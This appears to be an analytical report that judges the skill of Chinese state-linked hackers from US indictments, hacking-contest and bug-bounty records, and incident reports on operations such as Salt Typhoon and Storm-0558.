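Chengdu 404 was a real business, with a website that advertised elite "white hat" hackers and listed police and military customers. The Justice Department (2020) charged its president Qian Chuan, technical vice president Jiang Lizhi and big data manager Fu Qiang over intrusions against more than 100 victims. Security companies had tracked some of Qian and Jiang's work as APT41.

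Both men had been exposed to good malware for years. Jiang used to work at a company that also employed Tan Dailin, the alleged developer of ShadowPad. In 2012 and 2013 Qian worked with other hackers on a program for controlling Winnti, malware that only a small circle had at the time. Yet in November 2012 Jiang told another hacker he wanted to get better at attacking Linux systems.

The most demanding work in the indictment is a series of supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. From June 2015 to February 2017, the group had access to a European communications provider whose software was popular with businesses. The group compromised dozens of the provider's computers, viewed source code and the certificates that prove software is genuine, and took customers' login details. In January 2017, it used a customer account to enter an American hardware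 maker, whose losses exceeded $1 million. In some supply-chain attacks, prosecutors allege, the malicious code stayed encrypted unless it landed on a chosen victim's computer, so an analyst who found it elsewhere would have had trouble learning what it did.

The same people also did much cruder things. In 2019 and 2020 they ran what prosecutors call a massive campaign, using publicly available exploits for newly announced flaws in the hope of reaching victims before they installed the fixes. They then installed remote-control malware that anyone could get. On the side, they used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In December 2017 Jiang reported that mining had begun on a Singapore network of more than 7,000 machines, though at most about 1,000 had been online at once. He looked for new victims in lists of publicly traded companies. A colleague compared the work to playing the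 lottery and complained of spending days failing to take over the server that controlled logins at a large retailer.

To an investigator who saw only the mining, these men would probably have looked like middling criminals, but their encrypted supply-chain code alone might have placed them among the best in China. They evidently used whatever was good enough for the job. A crude intrusion is therefore weak evidence of the limits of the attackers' skill, and Chengdu 404's work varied so much that it is hard to rate the company as a whole.

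The relationship with the state also looks looser than in Hainan. Prosecutors say the shared goal was commercial success for the company and money for its members. Jiang told an associate that he was "very close" to the MSS, and the two agreed that this protected him from the police "unless something very big happens". He may have been showing off, but he also advised the associate to leave domestic targets alone, which suggests he took the limits of that protection seriously.

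### i-Soon and two men who sold what they could

In the i-Soon case, announced in March 2025, the Justice Department charged two police officers and eight people who had worked for the company. Leaked files had already shown how i-Soon worked, and the case adds detail on who chose the targets. The department accuses Wang Liyu, an officer in Chengdu, and Sheng Jing, an officer in Shenzhen, of ordering attacks on dissidents and news organisations. In May 2017 Wang, as i-Soon's customer, gave the company the username and password of the administrator account for a New York newspaper's website.

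i-Soon also hacked some targets before it had a buyer. In July 2022 its employees broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly, then offered the contents to several MSS branches. As a selling point, they cited a message to one of the legislature's representatives from members of a religious organisation banned in China.

Some of the most valuable material i-Soon's people sold came from someone else. Prosecutors say a "close associate" of the firm had obtained access to inboxes at the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India and South Korea. Chen Cheng, i-Soon's chief operating officer, handled the sales. He was still trying to sell the South Korean inboxes in late 2022, after leaving i-Soon, but the associate had lost access and never regained it. The indictment does not name the associate, who may have been a better hacker than anyone on i-Soon's payroll.

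In 2018 Chinese police themselves used i-Soon's Gmail-hacking software to get into the account of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper, which may have required little skill from them.

Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai worked with even less structure. Their indictment, which the Justice Department also released in March 2025, covers June 2018 to November 2020. Yin broke into networks, and Zhou sold the data or the access. They shared servers and malware with other hackers, including a former PLA member whose account helped pay for the servers. Prosecutors don't identify any officer who gave them orders, and they describe the buyers only as customers or interested clients. The state may still have directed them. When it announced all the March 2025 charges, the Justice Department said that the freelancers and i-Soon employees worked on police and MSS orders as well as on their own initiative.

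Yin's motives seem simple. Courthouse News reports a 2013 chat in which he said he wanted to "mess with the American military" and break into a big target to earn enough for a car. NTD's *US Charges 12 Chinese Hackers, Intelligence Officials for Massive Hacking Campaign* reports that an associate suggested attacking the subsidiaries and partners of large American companies because they were easier targets, and Yin agreed. Choosing targets this way is sensible but takes no technical skill.

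The methods prosecutors describe are mostly simple, though they call the scheme "sophisticated". The group scanned networks for weaknesses, used public code to exploit a known flaw in 2019, and logged in with stolen passwords. Once inside, it installed widely available web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web page. The money-laundering charge concerns about $466 in bitcoin payments for rented servers. Using these methods and the rented servers, the group got into a defence contractor with more than 400 employees, a think tank specialising in American defence policy, a county government and a hospital system. It also searched a foreign conglomerate's files for folders with names like "Warship Design Centers".

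In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin over an intrusion into its own systems that had come to light in late 2024, according to SentinelOne. Yin had used public exploits in 2019, and five years later he was allegedly breaking into the Treasury. He may have become more skilled or been given better tools, or the Treasury may have been easier to breach than expected. In March 2025 the government also sanctioned Zhou and his company, Shanghai Heiying, accusing him of selling data from sensitive American networks, according to VOA.

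### Xu Zewei and his supervisors in Shanghai

The charges against Xu give the clearest picture of intelligence officers directing a contractor day by day, in this case officers from the Shanghai State Security Bureau. Xu allegedly worked for Shanghai Powerock, and his co-defendant Zhang Yu for Shanghai Firetech. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* (2026) describes some of the exchanges. On 19 February 2020 Xu told an officer that he had got into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists studying COVID-19. Xu later confirmed that he had the contents.

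A year later the same people were exploiting Microsoft Exchange servers in the Hafnium campaign, which the FBI says compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. On 28 February 2021 Xu updated an officer on his successes, and the officer told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. The bureau was apparently collecting results from more than one hacker and sharing them out. At an international law firm, the intruders searched the mail for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS", presumably to learn what Americans knew about the ministry.

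In this account, the officers did much of the planning. Xu's part required competence, but once he had a working exploit, installing a web shell and copying mailboxes was not exceptionally hard. Prosecutors say the web shells were specific to Hafnium at the time, though, so somebody in the group was writing or adapting tools.

Nobody has publicly established where the exploit came from. On 5 January 2021 a well-known Taiwanese researcher, Orange Tsai, announced that he had found a very serious flaw. It was one of those Hafnium was using that month, and the coincidence led to theories that Hafnium had hacked him or Microsoft's staff. SentinelOne raises another possibility, that the Shanghai bureau obtained his research and passed it to Xu and Zhang. An earlier American case provides a partial precedent, since the Guangdong State Security Department gave malware to hackers it worked with. But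 this is speculation, and two people can find the same flaw independently. If the bureau did supply the exploit, Hafnium's most famous success is evidence that the bureau's officers could collect other people's discoveries, but much weaker evidence of the hackers' own ability.

Police arrested Xu in Milan as he left a plane from China, according to the Justice Department. A grand jury had indicted him in November 2023, but the charges were still sealed. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, and he appeared in a Houston court on nine counts. The Justice Department said he would stay in custody until a detention hearing on 30 April. Zhang was still at large. If the case reaches trial, defence lawyers can challenge the government's account of how a state security bureau runs its contractors.

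### The argument that contractors come in tiers

SentinelOne uses these cases to argue that Chinese contractors form a hierarchy. It puts firms like i-Soon, which often worked as a subcontractor for better companies, at the bottom. Chengdu 404 might be a step up, with steady business and several offices. Contractors like Xu and Zhang are closest to the government. They carried out specific tasks for MSS officers instead of stealing data and hoping somebody would want it, which SentinelOne takes as a sign of a lasting, trusting relationship with the ministry's most important regional office. Front companies such as Wuhan Xiao Rui Zhi are a separate category because the state runs them itself.

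An officer with a valuable exploit or a sensitive target has good reason to give it to people who do what he asks and keep quiet about it, rather than to a company that sells stolen email to dozens of bureaus. Shanghai Firetech also seems to have had more varied tools than i-Soon. Its filings cover software for remotely collecting files from Apple computers and evidence from routers, mobile phones and smart home appliances. Yin Wenji, the firm's head, gave a talk on bypassing Apple's disk encryption in 2015, five years before the company filed for protection of its Apple tool.

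But SentinelOne concedes that Firetech may never have used any of the tools described in the filings in an attack. Some have legitimate uses in forensics, though SentinelOne found none of the advertising it would expect if Firetech sold them for defence. Firetech paid insurance for only 32 full-time employees, although its Chongqing subsidiary was probably larger. Before Firetech worked for the MSS, Zhang and Yin Wenji had founded a company that made an app telling students about campus events.

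The tiers mainly reflect trust rather than skill. Chengdu 404 used the most technically varied methods of the six cases, but SentinelOne puts it in the middle tier. Xu was closer to the state, but his alleged work consisted largely of getting into mail systems and copying what his supervisors asked for. An officer might prefer a contractor because he is discreet, nearby or an old friend.

Firms at different levels also deal with each other. Zhou tried to sell Yin Kecheng's work through i-Soon, whose executives scolded Zhou for being only a broker but also considered merging with his company. Yin, whom the Treasury later accused of breaking into its network, was therefore looking for customers through one of the "bottom feeders". American authorities have also linked Yin to Silk Typhoon, Microsoft's newer name for Hafnium, the group in which Xu and Zhang took direct orders. SentinelOne thinks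 Yin probably worked alongside them but can't tell whether he was an employee, a subcontractor or a separate hire.

The Guangdong case doesn't fit the hierarchy well either, because the hackers worked closely with the state on some jobs and for themselves on others. The Justice Department alleges that a hacker named Li and his partner stole business information for their own profit, in one instance attempting extortion, and also stole material for the MSS with help from one of its officers.

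The prosecutors' account of Xu's conduct includes many specific instructions, but in the same announcement the Justice Department says that China's contractors hack largely indiscriminately and sell what they find. Each description may be true of different jobs. FDD also calls Powerock a likely front company, which would put Xu closer to the state-run operations than to the contractors.

A contractor's closeness to the MSS is probably most useful for predicting what it might receive. A trusted firm is more likely to get an exploit that the state wants to keep secret, and to work with officers who know exactly whose email they want. Defenders still can't safely assume that low-status contractors will have only poor tools, because contractors know one another and trade.

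### The companies behind Salt Typhoon

In August 2025 the United States and allied governments named several Chinese companies, including Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, in an advisory about Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into telecommunications companies around the world. SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice* traces both companies to Yu Yang, who owns 55% of Huanyu Tianqiong and half of Zhixin Ruijie. Qiu Daibing holds the other 45% of Huanyu Tianqiong through another company, and the two men filed patents together.

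The same two names appear among the winners of a 2012 student contest run by Cisco, the American company whose routers and firewalls Salt Typhoon later attacked. Cisco's Networking Academy teaches students to set up and run its equipment, and has trained more than 200,000 people in China. Yu's team came second in Sichuan province, while Qiu's came first there and then third nationally. Both were students at Southwest Petroleum University, whose computer science programme had the Education Ministry's lowest rating, C-minus.

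The identification rests on matching names and records. Yu Yang is a common name, but Qiu Daibing is not, and a LinkedIn profile in that name lists the university and an employer whose name partly matches Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. SentinelOne estimates that about 3,194 people in China are called Qiu Daibing, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. The frequencies it gives, 0.27% for the surname and 0.000845% for the given name, imply about 32 people in a population of 1.4 billion. The lower figure makes the match considerably stronger.

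The two men's role is less clear. SentinelOne writes that they hacked more than 80 telecommunications companies, but shareholdings and joint patents don't show who did the hacking. The men might have done it themselves, managed people who did, or sold the tools. Neither is a defendant in the six cases above.

If they did take part, their training fits the work. A student who wins a networking contest knows how routers pass traffic, how administrators configure them and what a normal setup looks like. That knowledge would help someone who controlled a telephone company's equipment to collect data without breaking anything. The contest is no evidence that either man could find an unknown flaw in a Cisco product. SentinelOne concludes that a degree from a prestigious university is a weak guide to ability, which seems right. A bureau can recruit operators from a far larger pool than the graduates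 of a few famous programmes.

### Does getting caught mean poor skill?

Some of these people made basic mistakes. Prosecutors tied Yin Kecheng to a victim partly because an internet address associated with one of his personal accounts had requested stolen data from a web shell there. Careful operators keep their personal accounts separate from their work. Prosecutors also quoted a message in which Jiang called himself a classic example of keeping a low profile.

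Even careful hackers have many chances to make a traceable mistake over a long career. If a hacker makes an average of one such mistake per hundred intrusions, the chance that he has made at least one after 100 intrusions is about 63%. Someone five times as careful would still have an 18% chance after 100 intrusions, and would reach 63% after 500. Jiang had been hacking professionally since at least 2007, 13 years before the charges, and APT40's alleged campaign ran for seven years. Being identified is therefore only weak evidence that people this active were careless, and it is no evidence that they were bad at breaking in.

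Xu's arrest is even weaker evidence of his technique. Investigators had presumably identified him by November 2023, but they caught him because he flew to a country that cooperates with the United States. He may have stopped hacking by then. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese firms linked to Salt Typhoon behind dozens of tech patents* reports that Powerock closed in April 2021 and that he later worked for the security company Chaitin Tech and then a semiconductor firm. The article's headline confuses Salt Typhoon with Silk Typhoon, so its details call for some caution. If it is right about his jobs, a person can hack for the MSS for a while and then return to ordinary employment.

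Prosecutors also choose whom to charge and how much to reveal. They need American victims and evidence they are willing to make public. Most of i-Soon's victims were in Asia, and a New York grand jury might never indict a hacker who targeted only that region. Prosecutors can prove a break-in without describing every tool the intruder had, and describing them all might expose how the FBI got its information. SentinelOne suspects that the FBI knows of other campaigns by Shanghai Firetech and has kept them private. An indictment is therefore better evidence of a group's minimum capabilities than of its full capabilities.

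None of the defendants in the six cases appears in these documents as an elite researcher, as one would expect from Benincasa's account of the division of labour. This is only modest support for his account, because a researcher who reports a flaw to the Chinese authorities, as the law requires, has not broken into anything, so American prosecutors would have little to charge him with even if the MSS then used the flaw.

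## What hacking contests and bug bounties show about top researchers

Elite researchers seldom appear in indictments, but many have put their names to their work. Hacking contests publish lists of winners, and software companies publicly credit people who report flaws to them. Contest organisers see the attack succeed, and a company tries to reproduce a flaw before it gives credit, so these lists are better evidence of technical skill than a contractor's brochure. However, they cover only people who wanted the credit.

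### What contests and bounties measure

Pwn2Own, which began in Vancouver in 2007, is the best-known exploit contest. Its organisers announce which products contestants may attack and what each successful attack will earn. Every product has the latest fixes installed, so contestants must arrive with zero-days that let them take control of the machine. *From Vegas to Chengdu*, in which Benincasa draws together the Chinese results, describes a contestant, Chen Liang, who broke into Windows 8.1, Adobe Flash and Apple's Safari browser. Chen said he had prepared by shutting himself in a rented room for two months to study their code.

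Attackers often need several flaws that work together, known as an exploit chain. To take full control of an iPhone, for example, an attacker has to get past the restrictions on apps, then those on the wider system, then those on the kernel, the core of the operating system.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. The report must let the company reproduce the problem, but the researcher usually doesn't have to build a complete attack. A bounty report is therefore mostly evidence that someone can find flaws, while a contest win is evidence that they can also turn them into a working exploit. But bounties run all year, so they better show who finds flaws steadily.

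Hacking contests and bug bounties don't test whether a person could stay hidden in a ministry's network for six months. No defender is hunting for the contestant, and the organisers have already picked the target.

Many more people enter capture-the-flag contests, in which they solve security puzzles in simulated systems. Dakota Cary and Benincasa analysed more than 120 Chinese hacking contests for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. One Shanghai series has attracted more than 5,000 teams from around the world since 2017. Such contests are good for training students and spotting the able ones. But whoever wrote the puzzle already knew the answer, so solving it is weaker evidence that a person can find an unknown flaw.

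### Chinese teams at Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup

Chinese teams took 13% of Pwn2Own's prize money in 2014, 42% in 2015, 68% in 2016 and nearly 80% in 2017, when they won $665,000 of $833,000. The top five teams in 2017 were all Chinese, and they came from three companies. Three teams were from the technology company Tencent, one was from the security company Qihoo 360, and one was from Chaitin, a start-up founded by former members of university hacking teams.

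In 2018 the Chinese government barred researchers from entering hacking contests abroad. According to MERICS's *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first*, the ban also meant they could no longer use these contests to recommend themselves to international employers.

Nobody tried to hack an iPhone or a Google Pixel phone at Pwn2Own in 2022 or 2023, ending a 15-year run of attacks on Apple products. Benincasa thinks this is better explained by the absence of the Chinese teams that specialised in these phones than by the phones having become unbreakable. If he is right, very few people anywhere could do this work, and nobody replaced those teams. Money may also explain it, because anyone who could still break into an iPhone could sell the exploit for more elsewhere. In late 2023 a Russian company was offering up to $20 million for exploit chains against phones, while the top contestants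 at Pwn2Own that year could earn up to $530,000.

The Tianfu Cup, which began in Chengdu in November 2018, became the main exploit contest for Chinese researchers. Until 2023, contestants mostly attacked Western products. Winnona DeSombre, cited by Benincasa, counted 30 successful exploits against important American software at the 2021 contest, 40% more than at Pwn2Own that year. The Pangu Team, which belongs to the security company Qi An Xin, earned $300,000 for an exploit that took over an iPhone 13 Pro once its user clicked a link.

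A few teams won most of the money. 360 Vulcan, one of Qihoo's teams, won $382,500 in 2019, about 70% of the total payout. Another Qihoo team won 62% in 2020, and in 2021 the top three teams shared 83% of the $1.9 million in prizes. The 2021 winner, Cyber Kunlun, was a new company, but many of its researchers had just left 360 Vulcan.

Prize money probably exaggerates how few people could win. The hardest targets carry the largest prizes, so a team that breaks two or three of them can win most of the money. Companies also decide who enters. Tencent reportedly discouraged its employees from competing in 2020, and an anonymous source told Benincasa that firms like Qihoo group their researchers into a few teams, which leaves many talented people out. Not every successful contestant was Chinese, although Benincasa describes the teams that way. STAR Labs' *tianfu cup 2019* (2019) reports that Phan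 Thanh Duy, a researcher at the Singapore company, broke into Adobe's PDF reader at that contest.

### Who reports flaws to Microsoft, Google and Apple

Contests last a few days a year, so Benincasa also counted the bug reports that Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android programme credited from 2017 to 2023. He sorted them by the sender's company or research team and treated uncertain cases as foreign. The Apple figures come from another group's database, which ends in January 2022 and doesn't name individuals.

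By his count, Chinese researchers sent 27% of the reports. His separate figures for the three companies add up to 3,691 Chinese reports out of 13,846. But 14% of the reports were anonymous, and Chinese researchers may have sent some of those. Without the anonymous reports, the Chinese share is 31%.

Android depended on Chinese researchers the most. Benincasa puts their share of Android reports from 2017 to 2020 at 56%, but his counts of 916 Chinese reports and 955 from elsewhere give 49%. The Chinese share fell to about 37% over the next three years.

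At Microsoft, the Chinese share fell from 27% to 18% between the same two periods, even though Chinese researchers went from sending about 18 reports a month to 22. The share fell because the number of named reports from the rest of the world more than doubled.

From 2017 to 2020, Qihoo 360 accounted for nearly 70% of Chinese reports to Android, about 60% of those to Microsoft and 31% of those to Apple. Qihoo says it has more than 3,800 security experts, and Benincasa identified at least 19 research teams there. A small number of these people sent most of the reports, so the company's size does not fully explain its lead.

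### A quarter of the reports from one man

Yuki Chen helped his team, 360 Vulcan, win at Pwn2Own from 2015 to 2017 and then specialised in Microsoft's products. In 2020 he left Qihoo with several colleagues to set up Cyber Kunlun. Readers can follow him from one employer to the other in Benincasa's counts.

| Reports to Microsoft | 2017–2020 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone, including anonymous reporters | 3,156 | 4,401 |
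| From Chinese researchers | 863 | 783 |
| From Chen's team | 314 (360 Vulcan) | 319 (Kunlun Lab) |
| From Chen | 215 | 197 |
| Chen's share of the Chinese reports | 25% | 25% |

In the later period, Chen's team sent 41% of the Chinese reports and he sent 62% of the team's, so he accounted for about a quarter of the national total. At Qihoo, he had sent over two-thirds of the reports from 360 Vulcan, a team that may have had more than 40 members at the time.

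Zinuo Han's career followed a similar course. At Qihoo, he accounted for more than half of his team's reports to Android. After he moved to the phone maker OPPO, its reports rose sharply and his old team's dwindled. (Benincasa wrote in his study that Han went straight to OPPO in 2020, but in a later article that Han left Qihoo in 2019 and joined OPPO in 2021 after a short stay at Alibaba.) OPPO sent about 300 of the 680 Chinese reports to Android from 2021 to 2023, and Benincasa credits Han with the "overwhelming majority" of them. If that means at least 80%, Han sent more than a third of the Chinese total.

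The moves are better evidence than the totals. Chen found flaws at a slightly higher rate after leaving Qihoo, which suggests that the company's equipment and training were not the main reason for his results. US sanctions in May 2020 and the departure of other researchers around the same time also contributed to Qihoo's decline. Chen took colleagues with him, so his results may partly reflect how well the group worked together rather than his talent alone.

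Benincasa claims that the pool of top researchers is small and that China depends on it. These figures support the first claim better than the second. Without Chen, Chinese researchers would still have sent Microsoft 586 reports in three years, or about 16 a month. An intelligence service that wants a way into Windows needs only a few good flaws at the right time.

The total could understate the dependence on top researchers if they find most of the serious flaws. Microsoft's fixes for April 2022 are weak evidence of this, since they cover only one month. Kunlun Lab had reported 36 of the 145 flaws, about a quarter, but half of the ten that Microsoft rated critical.

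Benincasa also didn't count how many reports each individual submitted in other countries. A few people may dominate there too, as they do in many kinds of research, so the figures can't show that China relies on its top researchers more than the United States does.

### The Red 40

Before the contests began, patriotic hacking groups such as the Green Army and the Honker Union attracted thousands of users, but their inner circles did most of the technical work, Benincasa writes in RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem*. The essay summarises his longer study *Before Vegas* (2025), in which he follows 40 influential members he calls the Red 40. Kozy dates the Green Army, the first of these groups in China, to 1997. Over the next few years such groups attacked websites and networks in the United States, Taiwan and Japan, often during diplomatic quarrels.

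Some of the 40 founded security companies, including Knownsec. Others built security teams at Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei. Members of the group also led two of the Tencent laboratories whose teams later did well at Pwn2Own.

Benincasa's list of 40 hackers is a useful parallel, but it can't be used to estimate how many skilled hackers the groups had. Benincasa chose the 40 partly because they became important, so an equally good hacker who went into banking would not be on the list.

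The Red 40 also make it harder to separate researchers from contractors. They included Tan Dailin, the alleged developer of ShadowPad; Zhou Shuai, who prosecutors say sold stolen data; Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng, two of i-Soon's leaders; and Cai Jingjing, who heads Integrity Tech, a training company that analysts have linked to the threat group Flax Typhoon. These men came out of the same small community as the founders of China's best research laboratories, and many of those who went into state hacking knew one another personally.

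The jobs may have separated since then. Researchers like Yuki Chen can earn a good living from legal security work, which hardly existed in China in 2000. But investigators have had twenty years to identify the older generation, and some of today's contest winners could have second careers that nobody has discovered yet.

Early talent did not guarantee later quality, since running a business that depends on police contracts is a different job from finding flaws. Wu was among the technically advanced hackers of his generation, but the company he ran had no Linux malware to sell and hoped to get its exploits from a contest.

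### From finding flaws to attacking people

Even a perfect ranking of public researchers would be a limited guide to what Chinese state hackers can do. One reason is that a reported flaw may not lead to a working exploit. Some flaws only crash a program, and others are useless unless combined with two or three more. Contest results are better evidence of exploitation skill because the attack has to work, but they cover far fewer people.

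The reports also cover only flaws that researchers chose to give to the maker to fix, so a researcher's best find may be missing because he sold it elsewhere. Microsoft's highest bounty was $250,000 when Benincasa compared prices. NVWA, a buying programme launched by a centre at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, advertised up to $2 million for flaws in the iPhone's software and $2.8 million for Android. The average payout for a flaw was about $35,500.

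Benincasa chose Microsoft, Google and Apple because attackers of all nationalities had exploited their products most often. But Recorded Future found that Chinese state groups have mostly used zero-days in public-facing equipment, little of which appears in the bounty data apart from Microsoft's email server. Firewalls may well be easier to break into than an iPhone, in which case people far less celebrated than Yuki Chen could supply the exploits.

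Nobody has publicly tied most of these researchers to an attack. Hackers used an iPhone exploit from the 2018 Tianfu Cup against Uyghurs soon after the contest, but that doesn't show what the man who demonstrated it knew or wanted. Elite researchers and people who hack for the state sometimes work in the same places, though neither of the following cases shows a contest winner hacking for the state. If Cybersecurity Help is right, the alleged Hafnium hacker Xu Zewei later worked for Chaitin, which came third at Pwn2Own in 2017. Mandiant, an American security company, reported in 2013 that the PLA's Unit 61398 had recruited from the Zhejiang University school that hosts one of China's best student hacking teams.

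At least one top researcher says he refused to take part in illegal hacking. Qidan He, a Pwn2Own winner who entered university at 15, was head of security at the online retailer Pinduoduo. He said the company forced him out after he refused, and several of China's best-known researchers publicly took his side. The company evidently had other people for such work. It emerged in 2023, Benincasa writes, that Pinduoduo had put together a team of about 100 engineers and product managers to look for flaws in Android phones and spy on users.

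He was refusing an employer who wanted to spy on customers and competitors, and he might have answered an intelligence officer differently. Uren (2024) reports in *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* that individual Chinese researchers have said they want to improve security worldwide and are not driven by nationalism, though researchers who talk to a Western newsletter are presumably not the most nationalistic ones. He adds that it isn't clear what elite hackers in general think about working for national security purposes.

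The largest omission from these records is people who never enter. A PLA researcher who finds a flaw in Windows has no reason to report it to Microsoft, and his commanders would be unlikely to let him demonstrate it at a contest in Vancouver. If the army or the MSS employs twenty people as good as Yuki Chen, the contest and bounty records would look the same. The records therefore set a fairly high lower limit on China's elite talent, but no upper limit.

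### Fewer public results since 2023

In 2023 the Tianfu Cup added many Chinese products to its targets, but attacks on Western ones still earned the top prizes. Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2025) that contests in China now include Chinese electric vehicles, phones and computers, in line with the government's effort to rely less on foreign suppliers. Researchers who follow the prizes will spend more time on products that few Western organisations use.

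The Tianfu Cup did not take place in 2024 or 2025. It returned on 29 and 30 January 2026 with the Ministry of Public Security as organiser, according to the research group Natto Thoughts, cited in Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The targets still included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Chrome, but VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* puts the prize pool at about $140,000, a tenth of what it was in 2023. The organisers published no results, and their website blocked visitors from outside China. The best researchers may have stayed away because the prizes were so small, or the ministry may have rewarded them in some other way.

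Benincasa's bounty figures stop in 2023 as well, and the work has changed since. In 2026, 290 teams entered a contest that the Hong Kong government and a mainland research academy helped organise, according to 千龙网's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026). In the August final, 40 teams competed with AI agents they had designed, which searched a simulated network for flaws. If agents like these work well on real products, people who could never have found a serious flaw by hand may start to find them. Chen's quarter should then shrink, though it could grow if the best researchers also build the best agents.

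## What incident reports show about skill in actual intrusions

Incident reports are better evidence of what hackers do inside a network than contests or bug reports are. Investigators reconstruct intrusions from logs, leftover malware and altered settings, and governments and security companies publish some of the findings. Five Chinese operations are documented well enough publicly to compare.

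Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies and other targets. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 victim companies in 80 countries, according to the Wikipedia article *Salt Typhoon*. Volt Typhoon got into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and American agencies believe it wanted to be able to disrupt them in a war. In 2023 a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. UNC3886 attacked all four of Singapore's major phone companies. UNC5221 and closely related groups hid BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gave them continuing access, in the networks of American law firms and technology companies.

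| Operation | How the intruders got in | What they made themselves | How long they stayed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | Known flaws and stolen logins; no zero-day observed | A tool for capturing network traffic | More than three years in one case | Not stated in the official advisory |
| Volt Typhoon | Known flaws, often with public exploit code; some zero-days | Very little | At least five years in some networks | Not stated in the official advisory |
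| Storm-0558 | A stolen signing key and a flaw unknown to Microsoft | Forged login tokens | At least six weeks | The State Department, through an alert it had written |
| UNC3886 in Singapore | A zero-day that bypassed a firewall, in one instance | Advanced tools, including rootkits; their origin is unclear | Not disclosed | The phone companies |
| BRICKSTORM | Often zero-days in network appliances; evidence often gone | A backdoor that they kept improving | 393 days on average | Mandiant investigated from March 2025; first clues unclear |

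### Getting in

Salt Typhoon broke in using fairly ordinary methods, although DFRLab's *The Eight Body Problem* (2024) called its campaign an "astounding structural compromise" of networks that hundreds of millions of Americans rely on. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an August advisory issued by agencies in 13 countries, named companies behind Salt Typhoon. It reported that the intruders were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that they had not been seen using a zero-day at that point. Some routers accepted the manufacturer's name as both username and password.

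Cisco Talos, the research arm of the company that made many of the routers, saw even less use of software flaws. It found only one incident in which the intruders had probably exploited a Cisco flaw, which dated from 2018. In all the others it investigated, they had valid logins. Cisco has an interest in blaming stolen passwords rather than its own products. The agencies also list two Cisco flaws from 2023 among those the group exploited, but Talos found no evidence to confirm such reports. The two accounts may draw on different victims, but both indicate that the group did not need new flaws.

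However, the intruders may have used zero-days that investigators did not observe. Talos does not know in every case how the intruders obtained the first logins, and the NSA and its partners call initial access a "critical information gap". The intruders routinely deleted logs. If they had used a zero-day to steal a password and then wiped the device, investigators might have seen only a login.

Volt Typhoon used both easy and hard methods. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners, the group often used publicly available exploit code but was also "adept at discovering and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities". In one case it probably got in through an unpatched firewall with a known flaw. The firewall also held the login of an administrator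 who controlled the whole network, which gave the intruders access to nearly everything on it.

UNC3886 and UNC5221 relied more heavily on zero-days. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes one case in which UNC3886 used a zero-day to get past a phone company's firewall. In 2023 the group used a zero-day in Fortinet equipment to install custom backdoors at several government organisations, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked APT UNC3886 targets Singapore telcos*. UNC5221 looked for zero-days in network appliances. TechRadar's *Under the radar* notes that these appliances are often missing from companies' equipment lists.

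Evidence of how the BRICKSTORM intruders got in is thin for a different reason. They stayed so long that the traces had often disappeared, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *BRICKSTORM Malware Campaign* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients. Investigators know that the group frequently broke in through edge devices and often used zero-days, but they can't say how often it got in by simpler means.

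### A signing key from 2016

Storm-0558 is the most technically unusual and best documented of the five cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and outside experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and lets the holder in without asking for a password again. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

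That key should have opened only personal mailboxes. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart, so the business mail service accepted passes signed with the consumer key. The group could therefore use the key to open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's hosted email service. It targeted 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

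How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft later admitted that it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

The group had been inside Microsoft before. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a network technology company, and gave one of its engineers a login to the corporate network. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised that engineer's computer. Between April and August 2021 the group used the computer to enter Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about cloud management and identity systems. Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the stolen key, but has produced no specific evidence.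 If Microsoft is right, the group was collecting what it needed about two years before it read the ambassador's mail.

The FBI and CISA told the Board that the group was highly sophisticated, and CISA pointed to its knowledge of identity systems. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The Aurora hackers had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their keys. Sustaining an interest in one subject for well over a decade is rare, and it probably mattered more in 2023 than any single trick. A less knowledgeable intruder who found the same key might not have realised what it gave access to.

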